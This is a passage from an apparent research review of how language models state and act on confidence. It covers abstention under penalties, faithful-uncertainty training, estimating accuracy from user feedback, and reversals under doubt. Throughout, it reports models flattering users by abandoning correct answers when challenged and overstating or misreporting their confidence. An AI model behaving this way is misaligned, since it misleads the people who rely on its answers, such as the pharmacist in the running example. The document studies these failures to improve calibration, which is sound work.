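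That difference could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of being right. If the model committed whenever the estimate was high enough, stated confidence would predict commitment almost perfectly and correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran statistically removed from stated confidence everything it shared with the answer probability. If the remainder were just noise, it should have predicted neither abstention nor correctness. It predicted abstention with a median score of 0.64, but its score for correctness was 0.49. So stated confidence seems to partly reflect a readiness to stand by the answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

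Probes of Gemma 4 gave a similar result. Right after the model answered, and before it was told it could abstain, a probe predicted whether it would abstain with a score of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was right scored only 0.66, about the same as combining the answer probability with the two stated ratings. In an earlier model, Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues probed activations from just before the answer and got a score of 0.59 for correctness. The same activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the corrected answer probabilities.

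These results limit what we can expect from asking a model to introspect. Its report carries information about a real internal state that also guides its behaviour, but that state is a poor indicator of whether the model is right. At the points these researchers examined, they did not find a much better estimate that the model was failing to report. Better introspection would make such a model more accurate about itself without making it much better at recognising its errors. This is not proof that the model has no better estimate, because a probe can miss information that a more complex classifier would find.

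For models of this kind, the behavioural results support correcting the confidence the model states, since the answer probability is a better basis for it. These results don't extend straightforwardly to models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran found the same link between stated confidence and commitment in 15 of 16 comparisons with reasoning models, but the answer probability no longer had a clear advantage. In four of the seven comparisons where he had both measures, stated confidence was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reasoning model has often settled on an answer before it writes the final letter, so the probability of that letter reveals little about any earlier uncertainty. There is no agreed replacement for this measure yet, so it is hard to say what a reasoning model's stated confidence should match.

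### When confidence guides action

If first-order confidence also shows in how a model uses its answer, the model's reported confidence can be wrong because it doesn't match what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects behaviour. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, first without letting it abstain, then telling it to abstain if no option seemed clearly right. It abstained on 57% of the questions in the second round. Its corrected answer probability from the first round was by far the best predictor of which questions it abstained on, ahead of their difficulty or subject. When that probability was 77%, the model was about as likely to abstain as to answer.

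To show that confidence was a cause of abstention, the researchers intervened in Gemma 3. They averaged its activations separately over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it wasn't, then used the difference to push its activations towards high or low confidence on new questions. It abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7% when pushed towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from moving probability between abstaining and the real answers. Most of the rest came from a change in how readily it abstained at a given level of confidence.

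Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached a much less encouraging result. They told models that a right answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost λ points. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c)λ,

so a model should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). When a wrong answer costs 10 points, the cutoff is about 91%. A model that is 80% confident can expect to lose 1.2 points by answering and should abstain.

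The models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points. Their stated confidence and their behaviour hardly changed as the penalty grew. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, ten models lost heavily at penalties of 10 or more.

Wang and colleagues then used a simple rule to decide when each model should answer, based on its stated confidence and the right cutoff. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models did better, but none reached a positive score. If their stated confidence had been calibrated, the rule could not have lost points on average, since it answers only when the expected score is at least zero. The remaining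 loss therefore comes from overstated confidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, about two-thirds of the original loss came from not acting on its stated confidence and one-third from overstating it.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues told their models directly to abstain when unsure, or gave them a cutoff such as 70%, while Wang and colleagues gave only a penalty from which the models had to work out the cutoff. Even direct instructions didn't always work. Gemma 3 rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction, and they dropped a Llama model because it abstained only 4% of the time. GPT-4o abstained too often when given cutoffs. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a cutoff of only about 46%. Models can apparently use confidence to control what they do, but whether they do, and how cautiously, depends heavily on how they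 are asked.

Pal and colleagues found similar gaps in other kinds of action. They asked models for the probabilities of future events and then let them bet on those events at market odds. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Most models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so the researchers think the models understood the task. But a model that backs whichever outcome it rates more likely would pass the coin test, where neither side is more likely, and still get some of the market bets wrong. If it gives an event 80% and the market gives it 90%, it would bet that the event will happen, when the right bet is that it won't. Some of these bets may therefore show poor betting and not a hidden belief.

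Their search experiment is easier to interpret. Models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool, described as reliable, if they were unsure. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some models. Confidence also only moderately predicted which answers the models would defend when challenged. Better calibrated models were not reliably more consistent in any of these tests.

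There are signs that calibration is improving in at least one kind of task, judging other models' output. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares successive generations of models on this task and finds that the stated confidence of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is better calibrated than that of their predecessors.

Correcting a model's confidence won't be enough if its choices don't follow that confidence. A drug assistant could assign its answer a perfectly calibrated probability of 60%, report that same figure, and still recommend a change of treatment without checking.

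### Faithful reports that are still wrong

One way to correct a model's reported confidence is to train it to state the confidence it actually has. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines faithful uncertainty as a match between a model's words and its internal state, rather than between its output and the world. Researchers usually estimate the internal state by repeated sampling, a convention that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also describes.

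Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, developed a training method for this. The model writes several responses to each question and attaches a confidence number to every sentence. The researchers estimate its real confidence in each sentence from how consistent its responses are, and reward it when the two numbers are close. They also ask the model to predict what fraction of its numbers will turn out to be faithful. If F is the true fraction and F′ the prediction, they calculate

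Z = 1 − (F′ − F)².

When a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the part of the training signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + Z. Z is 1 when the model predicted the response's faithfulness exactly, so that part of the signal doubles. In a second stage, another model turns the numbers into phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain".

The researchers report that this worked across ten tasks, although they trained on only one dataset, and that it improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. Accuracy didn't fall. This is good evidence that the gap between stated and first-order confidence comes partly from training, and that developers can narrow it.

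A report can faithfully describe a model's confidence and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the drug assistant answers "they interact" in nine runs out of ten, so the faithful number is 90%. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, the pharmacist sees the same misleading figure as before, even though the assistant has reported its confidence accurately. Recalibrating only the displayed number would make it match how often such answers are right, but it would no longer describe the assistant's confidence.

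The unanimous errors that Meyer and colleagues found show that this is a practical problem. Training a model to match its own consistency would teach DeepSeek Flash to state near certainty about the four trivia answers it got wrong every time. Earlier work had found that improving faithfulness could make calibration worse, so Liu and colleagues try to limit this by including separate rewards for accuracy and calibration. But a model can't be both fully faithful and fully calibrated while its first-order confidence is wrong. If that confidence is 90% and the model is right 60% of the time, no single stated number can match both.

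Faithfulness still helps the developers locate the remaining error. Once the report matches the first-order confidence, any mismatch between the report and the record must come from the first-order confidence.

### What a correction reaches

The drug assistant's developers could carry out the split on their own 400 answers. If the answer probabilities averaged 70%, then 20 of the 30 points of overconfidence would come from the report and 10 from the answer probabilities. Changing the number on the screen to 70% would remove only the 20 points that came from the report. The developers should check each probability level separately, because probabilities of 50% on half the answers and 90% on the other half would also average 70%. The assistant might be overconfident only at the highest level.

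They could also have a program replace 70% with 60% before the pharmacist sees it. The displayed figure would then be right on average, but this would still correct only what the assistant reports. Until the replacement, the assistant would act as if its answer were 70% likely to be right, including when it decides whether to consult a second database.

Changing the first-order confidence requires a change inside the model or in the evidence it reasons from. The steering experiment with Gemma 3 suggests that a general reduction in confidence might make a model far more cautious without making it much better at choosing where to be cautious. Moving from the strongest push towards confidence to the strongest push towards doubt cut the share of questions the model answered from 93% to 33.5%, but accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

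## How models respond to evidence about their own accuracy

Developers can also change the evidence a model reasons from, for example by putting its record in the prompt. To follow the Calibration Rule, the drug assistant would have to work out how often its 400 past answers were right and apply that figure to its next answer. The developers could supply the figure, 60%, themselves. But an assistant in daily use might have only a history of conversations in which some pharmacists thanked it and a few complained.

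### Working out a record from feedback

*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could work out their accuracy from a history of their answers and a user's replies. Each model had 50 sessions of 50 questions from 20 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Another language model played the user and replied to each answer. The user was an expert in three subjects, in which it was instructed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In the other subjects, it sometimes accepted wrong answers. In one session, Qwen-Plus gave a wrong figure for the share of Americans who value a free press, and the user thanked it and called the news reassuring.

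After each session, the researchers compared estimates of the model's accuracy in each subject, based on five levels of information:

- no information, with an estimate of 50% for every subject
- the model's own estimate, without any history
- an estimate from the users' replies, made either by the model or by a statistical method
- an exact count of right and wrong answers
- the exact accuracy figures, which the model only had to repeat

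They scored each set of estimates as

1 − average gap between estimated and actual accuracy,

so a score of 0.9 means that the estimates were off by 10 percentage points on average.

All 18 models repeated the exact figures perfectly. When they had to estimate their accuracy from the users' replies, they scored between 0.41 and 0.84, and 15 of them did worse than they had with no history. GLM-5, for example, answered 96% of the questions correctly, but its estimates were off by about 10 points without the history and by 43 points with it. A model this accurate can barely overestimate its accuracy, so the history must have made GLM-5 greatly underestimate it.

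Much of the trouble came from the feedback, and missing feedback did more damage than wrong feedback. The researchers used fixed rules to judge from the replies whether each answer was right or wrong, but for each model the rules gave a clear verdict on only 5 to 16% of the answers. When the researchers pooled each model's sessions and counted verdicts by subject, the average score was 0.85. Correcting the mistaken verdicts raised it to 0.89, and filling in the missing ones raised it to 1.

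The researchers also gave three models complete and correct verdicts on 398 questions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were off by about one point or less, but Qwen2.5-7B was off by more than 16 points, even though the task required only counting. The two stronger models handled a complete record quite well but had trouble with the kind of record an ordinary conversation provides.

### One average or one for each subject

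Yin and colleagues also compared five statistical methods that used the same verdicts. One gave every subject the same overall average, while the others estimated each subject separately. The overall average came closest for 14 of the 18 models. For GPT-5.5, the overall average scored 0.80, and no other method scored above 0.62.

This is an example of the reference-class problem. A session has 50 questions spread over 20 subjects, so each subject gets only two or three, and most of those have no clear verdict. When the researchers used better rules that could parse more of the replies, the overall average came closest for only 11 models.

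An overall average doesn't show which subjects a model is weak in. In a smaller test on six Qwen models that could use tools, the researchers checked whether subject-by-subject records are useful for prediction. They used each model's results on four questions per subject to predict its accuracy on the next four. The overall average predicted best for three models, and a subject-by-subject record predicted best for the other three. Counting by subject reduced the average error from 21 points to 17 for Qwen3-14B but increased it from 24 points to 29 for Qwen2.5-7B.

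Four questions are too few to settle the matter. If a model's true accuracy in a subject were 70%, a prediction of 70% would still differ from its score on four questions by about 19 points on average. The best predictions in the test were off by 17 to 24 points, so chance could account for most of the error.

The models also never saw these estimates while answering, so *LADDER* is evidence about whether models can work out how accurate they are, but not about whether they would change their confidence as a result.

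### Too sure or not sure enough

Without any history, seven of the models overestimated their accuracy and eleven underestimated it. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the expected calibration error of the confidence they stated with individual answers.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error in self-estimate (points) | Calibration error on individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 | +20.2 | 0.58 |
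| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6 | +25.1 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | +0.8 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8 | −5.9 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4 | −22.5 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8 | −68.2 | 0.05 |

Suppose developers told every model to be less confident, and each model's estimate of its own accuracy fell by 10 points. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate would improve from 25 points too high to 15, but Claude Opus 4.7's would worsen from about 22 points too low to about 32. All nine models that were right more than 90% of the time underestimated their accuracy. This is partly because they had little room to overestimate it, but that doesn't explain why some of the gaps were so large.

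The last column shows why it matters whether one corrects a model's estimate of its overall accuracy or its confidence in individual answers. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a low estimate of its overall accuracy but was well calibrated on individual answers. GPT-5.4 estimated its overall accuracy almost perfectly, yet it gave more than 70% confidence to about nine in ten of its wrong answers. A conciliationist could reasonably tell GPT-5.4 to adjust its confidence in individual answers to match its overall estimate, but the same advice would make Claude Opus 4.7 badly underconfident.

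### Learning from successes and failures

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether seeing its past results changes a model's confidence on new tasks. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to write code, choosing tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if its code worked and lost a dollar if it didn't, and declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the model could see all its earlier decisions and their results, and it stated its probability of success.

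Even at the ninth contract, every model's average prediction was above 50%. Eight results are a short record, so a model with good reason to expect an 80% success rate on ordinary coding tasks could reasonably stay above 50% even if four were failures. But GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, which is harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident.

Sonnet 3.5's decisions changed more than its stated confidence did. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers. It had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve, but it already had some ability to do so, so declining more offers raised its profits. Suppose a model is offered 100 tasks, can do 50 of them, and gains a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it declines the 50 it is least sure of, and can do 35 of the rest,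 it earns 35 − 15 = 20 dollars. Declining 50 at random would earn it nothing on average. A general loss of confidence can therefore improve a model's decisions, but only if the model can already rank its tasks to some extent.

Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, whereas the models Wang and colleagues tested almost never abstained, even when mistakes were heavily penalized. But the contracts in Barkan and colleagues' study had equal gains and losses, so the cutoff for accepting one was 50%, apart from any aversion to risk. Their analysis also fitted each model's attitude to risk, making it easier for decisions to count as consistent.

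In another experiment, ten models worked through long software repairs and predicted their chances of success after every step. They had no record of graded results to learn from. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

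### Showing a model its calibration record

*REHEARSE* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the drug assistant's case. A model first plays a game in which it answers questions, states its confidence, and receives a score. The scoring rule is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting its real confidence. The researchers then summarize how the model's confidence compared with its results and put this summary before new questions, without retraining the model.

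Models that saw the summary stated more moderate confidence on the new questions. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the method had the best accuracy, calibration error and Brier score of the methods compared, though another was slightly better at discrimination.

This is the best evidence here that a model can use its calibration record on new questions. But it concerns stated confidence, so the model's first-order confidence may not have changed. A game that punishes overconfidence might also make a model more cautious whatever its record contains. One test would be to give an overconfident model a false record of underconfidence. If the model is following the record, its confidence should go up.

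Lower calibration error also doesn't show that a model has learned which answers to doubt. In *CALIBER* (2026), one method tested on maths problems had a calibration error of only 0.023 but a discrimination score of 0.508, barely above chance. One would expect these scores if the method gave almost every answer the same confidence, and *LADDER* showed that models are very good at repeating a figure.

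### When feedback lowers confidence in the wrong answers

Feedback can even make discrimination worse. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models from the Gemma and Llama families on word pairs. For some pairs, the prompt supplied both words and the model had to copy the second. For others, the model made up the second word. Later in the same conversation, the model had to say where each second word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right.

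Feedback reduced the odds of a higher confidence rating by 14% (odds ratio 0.86). The effect was stronger in longer sessions and for words the models had made up. But the ratings did not show which answers were right. On the six-point scale, right answers were rated 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. These differences are tiny, but the change was in the wrong direction.

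Llama 3.3 70B showed a much larger effect. In the shorter sessions, feedback made it better at identifying where the words came from, but its discrimination score was 0.34, meaning its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

This finding may not apply to the drug assistant, because remembering who supplied a word is quite unlike judging whether two drugs interact, and the models tested were weaker than the best ones available in 2026. Ranjan and colleagues also point out that the feedback didn't explain why an answer was wrong, which may be why it lowered the models' confidence without making that confidence more accurate. The assistant's record of 240 right answers and 160 wrong ones has the same limitation unless it includes the questions and the reasoning.

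A model that describes its mistakes well has not necessarily learned from them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In most conditions, Lee revealed who wrote each answer after every attempt and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. But when the models saw the answers without any background information, it had the lowest accuracy, 23%, and the highest confidence, 88%. The sessions were separate, so DeepSeek V4 could not apply what it had said earlier, and the result shows only that a model can criticise itself fluently and still judge badly.

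### Records that don't fit the new question

Lee also compared two generations of OpenAI models on this task. GPT-4o was 86% confident and 25% accurate, while GPT-5.6 Sol was 64% confident and 63% accurate. Correcting GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence using GPT-4o's record would have made it far too low. Subtracting GPT-4o's overconfidence would have left it at about 4%, and replacing it with GPT-4o's accuracy would have left it at 25%. Three texts on one topic can't show how much the newer model has improved in general, but they show how misleading an old record can be. Recent models can still be overconfident, as DeepSeek V4 was by 65 points.

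The weight an old record deserves depends on how much the new version has in common with the old one. Suppose the developers retrain the drug assistant, and the new version gets 34 of its first 40 answers right. Combining these with the old 400 gives an accuracy of 274 out of 440, or 62%. The new answers alone give 85%. If each old answer counts for a tenth as much as a new one, the estimate is

(24 + 34) / (40 + 40) = 72.5%.

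No rule makes a tenth the right weight. The developers could avoid much of the guesswork by testing the new version on the old questions, provided the answers weren't in its training data.

A model's record can also be misleading when the questions change. Claude Opus 4.7 underestimated its accuracy on the 20 MMLU subjects by about 22 points, but on a sample of 150 harder questions from MMLU-Pro it estimated 75% and was right 76% of the time. If it had raised its estimate by 22 points based on the easier questions, it would have been about 21 points too high on the harder ones. GPT-5.4's estimate was almost exact on MMLU but 24 points too high on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate was 68 points too low on MMLU but almost exact on MMLU-Pro, so its first estimate may not have been a stable measure of its ability.

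Confidence in individual answers also varied with the task. Yin and colleagues had confidence figures for 16 models on three further tasks: school maths, coding and tool use. Twelve of the models were overconfident on at least one task and underconfident on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was 40 points below its score in coding and 17 points above its score in tool use. The scoring was fairly crude, but if the figures are roughly right, raising the model's confidence to match its coding record would make it more overconfident in tool use.

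If a record separates the kinds of question, developers can adjust it for a new mix. Suppose again that the drug assistant is right 90% of the time about common drugs and 30% of the time about new ones, and that its 400 questions were evenly divided. In a clinic where 80% of questions are about common drugs, its expected accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

The total of 240 right answers out of 400 isn't enough to work this out. But calculating a separate figure for each kind of question requires enough marked answers of each kind, and *LADDER* showed that these run out quickly.

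The marked answers may also be unrepresentative. In *LADDER*, the rules for reading feedback missed many of the confirmations that Qwen-Max received, such as "that was accurate". Only half of its marked answers were right, compared with 79% of all its answers. The drug assistant's record could be skewed in the same way if pharmacists reported errors more often than right answers. If they reported half of its 160 errors and a tenth of its 240 right answers, the record would show 24 right answers out of 104. An assistant that didn't correct for this would be 23% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time.

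## When doubt from others improves or damages answers

Pharmacists can also object before the conversation is over. Suppose the drug assistant answers that two drugs interact, and the pharmacist replies, "Are you sure?" She has added no fact about the drugs, so if her question is evidence at all, it is higher-order evidence. Its strength depends on when she asks it. If she asks after every answer, it is no evidence of an error. But suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, and she asks after half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. The assistant should then lower its confidence to

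0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 64%.

It is still more likely to be right than wrong, so it should keep its answer.

In practice, the assistant won't know how often she challenges right and wrong answers. It may also change its answer for a reason unrelated to evidence, since developers train models partly on people's ratings and people like to be agreed with. Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with its users sycophancy. A model may make the same change to an answer because of good evidence or because of sycophancy, so it helps to look first at whether such changes make answers better or worse.

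### The break-even rule

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give a simple rule for yes-or-no questions. Let a be the proportion of first answers that are right, h the proportion of right answers that the model reverses, and b the proportion of wrong answers that it reverses. Each reversal turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one, so accuracy changes by

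(1 − a)b − ah.

This is positive only if

b/h > a/(1 − a).

The ratio b/h is the model's selectivity, or how many times more likely it is to revise a wrong answer than a right one. At 90% accuracy, selectivity has to be more than nine for doubt to improve the model's answers overall.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. When challenged, it reverses 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Although it is three times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, it corrects only 30 errors and makes 90 new ones. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. To break even, it would have to correct 90 of its 100 original errors. If it reversed more than a ninth of its right answers, it would lose accuracy even if it corrected every original error.

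The threshold rises quickly with accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time needs a selectivity of 1.5, while one that is right 95% of the time needs 19. With more than two options the threshold is higher, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

### Asking models to think again

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models' answers on seven kinds of task. On average, the models reversed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by about 17 points. Every model reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, but not by enough to prevent a loss of accuracy. GPT-4 began with 88% accuracy and reversed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its selectivity, the ratio of these rates, was therefore 2.9, but had to be at least 7.6 to keep accuracy from falling.

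The models' accuracy fell by an average of 7 points when the researchers asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 when they said "I don't think so, are you sure?" Responding more strongly to the second wording is reasonable in itself, since it expresses disagreement, but the researchers used it whether or not the answer was right. They contrast the models with students, who usually gain marks by changing answers on reflection. But students can choose which answers to reconsider, whereas the researchers challenged every answer.

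*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models also struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes made them less accurate.

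Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models to think again carefully. On two sets of reasoning questions, the models' first answers were right 62 to 70% of the time. To keep the same accuracy, a model therefore had to correct wrong answers at only about 1.6 to 2.3 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones (the break-even selectivity). GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but still became less accurate. GPT-4o changed fewer answers and did not become less accurate.

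*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that self-correction works with an unbiased prompt and a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). Pawitan and Holmes also used a temperature of zero, so that setting can't be enough on its own. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models could recover, within a single response, from errors that researchers had inserted into their reasoning. This is compatible with the earlier failures, because noticing a mistake while solving a problem is different from deciding which finished answers to give up.

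### The expert-disagreement audit

Tang and Lin designed an audit to separate the effects of reconsidering, of disagreement, and of the dissenter's credentials. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered a question, they tested three separate follow-ups to that same answer. They asked the model to reconsider, told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, or added that this assistant specialised in the subject. The other assistant never gave a reason.

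The table shows the results for expert disagreement. The last four models answered only 250 questions, with different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the first five.

| Model | First accuracy (%) | Right answers reversed (%) | Wrong answers reversed (%) | Selectivity | Break-even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 16.9 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
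| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7 | 10.2 | 22.6 | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 15.5 | 62.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7 | 11.4 | 65.6 | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2 | 12.6 | 22.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 90.0 | 7.1 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
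| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

All five main models lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Llama and Mistral, the two small open models, lost the least because they corrected nearly two-thirds of their errors. Only Claude Opus 4.8 passed the threshold, but it reversed only seven answers, correcting four errors and introducing three, for a net gain of one answer out of 249. It reversed the same proportions of right and wrong answers when simply asked to reconsider, so there is no sign that the disagreement itself helped.

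The expert label accounts for only part of the damage. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 5.7% of its right answers when asked to reconsider and 22.0% when an anonymous assistant disagreed. Labeling the assistant an expert raised this only to 23.3% and had no clear effect on accuracy. The label had a larger effect on GPT-4o-mini, which reversed 10.0% of its right answers after anonymous disagreement and 16.9% after expert disagreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when the disagreement came from an expert.

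### When giving way would help

Always giving way when another party disagrees helps a model only if that party is more accurate. Suppose a colleague independently answers the same 1,000 questions and is right 95% of the time. She will disagree with 45 of the model's 900 right answers and 95 of its 100 wrong ones, so always adopting her answer will raise the model's accuracy from 90% to 95%. If she is right only 80% of the time, she will disagree with 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and always adopting her answer will reduce the model's accuracy to 80%.

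A real colleague objects more often when the model is wrong, so her disagreement helps identify wrong answers. In the audit, the other assistant contradicted every answer, so with a model that was right 87% of the time, it was wrong 87% of the time. Nobody told the model this, so a loss of accuracy doesn't prove that it responded irrationally to what it knew. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes the general point that whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right. But the models in the audit also had an excerpt that was meant to settle the question, and they could have used it to decide which answers to keep.

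The models did respond to how reliable the dissenter seemed. In a further test of five models, Tang and Lin added "but they may be wrong" to the description of the expert, and all five reversed fewer answers. Claude Sonnet 4's reversals fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. When they said instead that the expert had answered similar questions correctly, all five models reversed more answers, though the increase was statistically significant for only two. These changes are in the right direction, but their size is harder to justify. Any expert may be wrong, so a reminder of this shouldn't remove most of an expert's influence.

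Tang and Lin also told models to return to the excerpt and change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Across three models, this reduced harmful reversals from 171 to 76, while helpful ones rose slightly, from 39 to 45. The models became much more selective, but they still lost more right answers than they gained.

The instruction worked less well when the dissenter gave an argument. Reversals towards a wrong answer fell from 24.7% to 20.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, and six other models showed no significant improvement. Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70% of its errors when it read an argument against its answer attributed to an expert, but it also abandoned 28% of its right answers. Its accuracy fell by almost 20 points, from 92%. The researchers had asked GPT-4o-mini itself to write the arguments.

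A model can return to the excerpt without breaking the Independence principle, even though it relies on the same reading ability that the disagreement puts in doubt. It would break the principle if it used its second reading to dismiss the disagreement and restore its full confidence. But Independence allows it to look for an error, and a second reading can find one.

### Its own answer and other people's advice

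In the test with arguments, the conversation did not include the models' earlier answers, and this may have made the models easier to sway. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this effect directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, told it what a fictitious second model had answered and how accurate that model was, and then asked for a final answer. They showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and hid it in others. They measured confidence from adjusted answer probabilities, so the results concern first-order confidence and not just Gemma's written output.

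Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. Seeing its first answer made Gemma about 21 points too confident on average, even when it received no advice. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model.

None of the philosophical views supports this. Under the equal weight view, a model shouldn't favour an answer merely because it is its own. Under the steadfast view, Gemma should keep the confidence its evidence supports, and seeing its own answer again adds nothing to that evidence.

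Gemma also gave too much weight to contrary advice. If c is its confidence in its first answer and r is the accuracy of an independent adviser who disagrees, its new confidence should be

c(1 − r) / (c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r).

*BASIL* (2025) also uses Bayes' rule to judge how far a model should change its mind. By this standard, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times too far on average when it couldn't see its first answer. It gave supporting advice only about 10% too much weight, so it was not simply following whatever it was told.

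The formula implies that Gemma should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched until its confidence was much higher than the adviser's accuracy, and then its rate of switching dropped sharply.

| Adviser's stated accuracy (%) | Confidence below which it should switch (%) | Confidence below which it usually switched (%) |
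|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 77 |
| 60 | 60 | 92 |
| 70 | 70 | 96 |

On questions with two options, Gemma usually deferred to an adviser who was right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss, when it was 75% confident in its own answer. When it was 92% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagreed, it should have lowered its confidence to about 88%, but it switched answers about half the time.

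The two biases partly cancel out. After contrary advice, Gemma was 30 points underconfident in its first answer when that answer was hidden from it, but about 9 points overconfident when the answer was visible. A developer who removed only the model's attachment to its own answers might therefore make it abandon them far too easily when challenged. GPT-4o also showed both biases, but a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all, so not all models share them.

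### Evidence or approval

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. But the adviser in their experiment was another model, so a tendency to please the user can't fully explain Gemma's deference. Shapira and colleagues tested how much it matters that a claim comes from the user. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 exam questions that the models normally answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The claim came from the user, a third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

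Models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from a credible source than from the user, and the rate rose with the source's stated accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But an unsupported claim influenced models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

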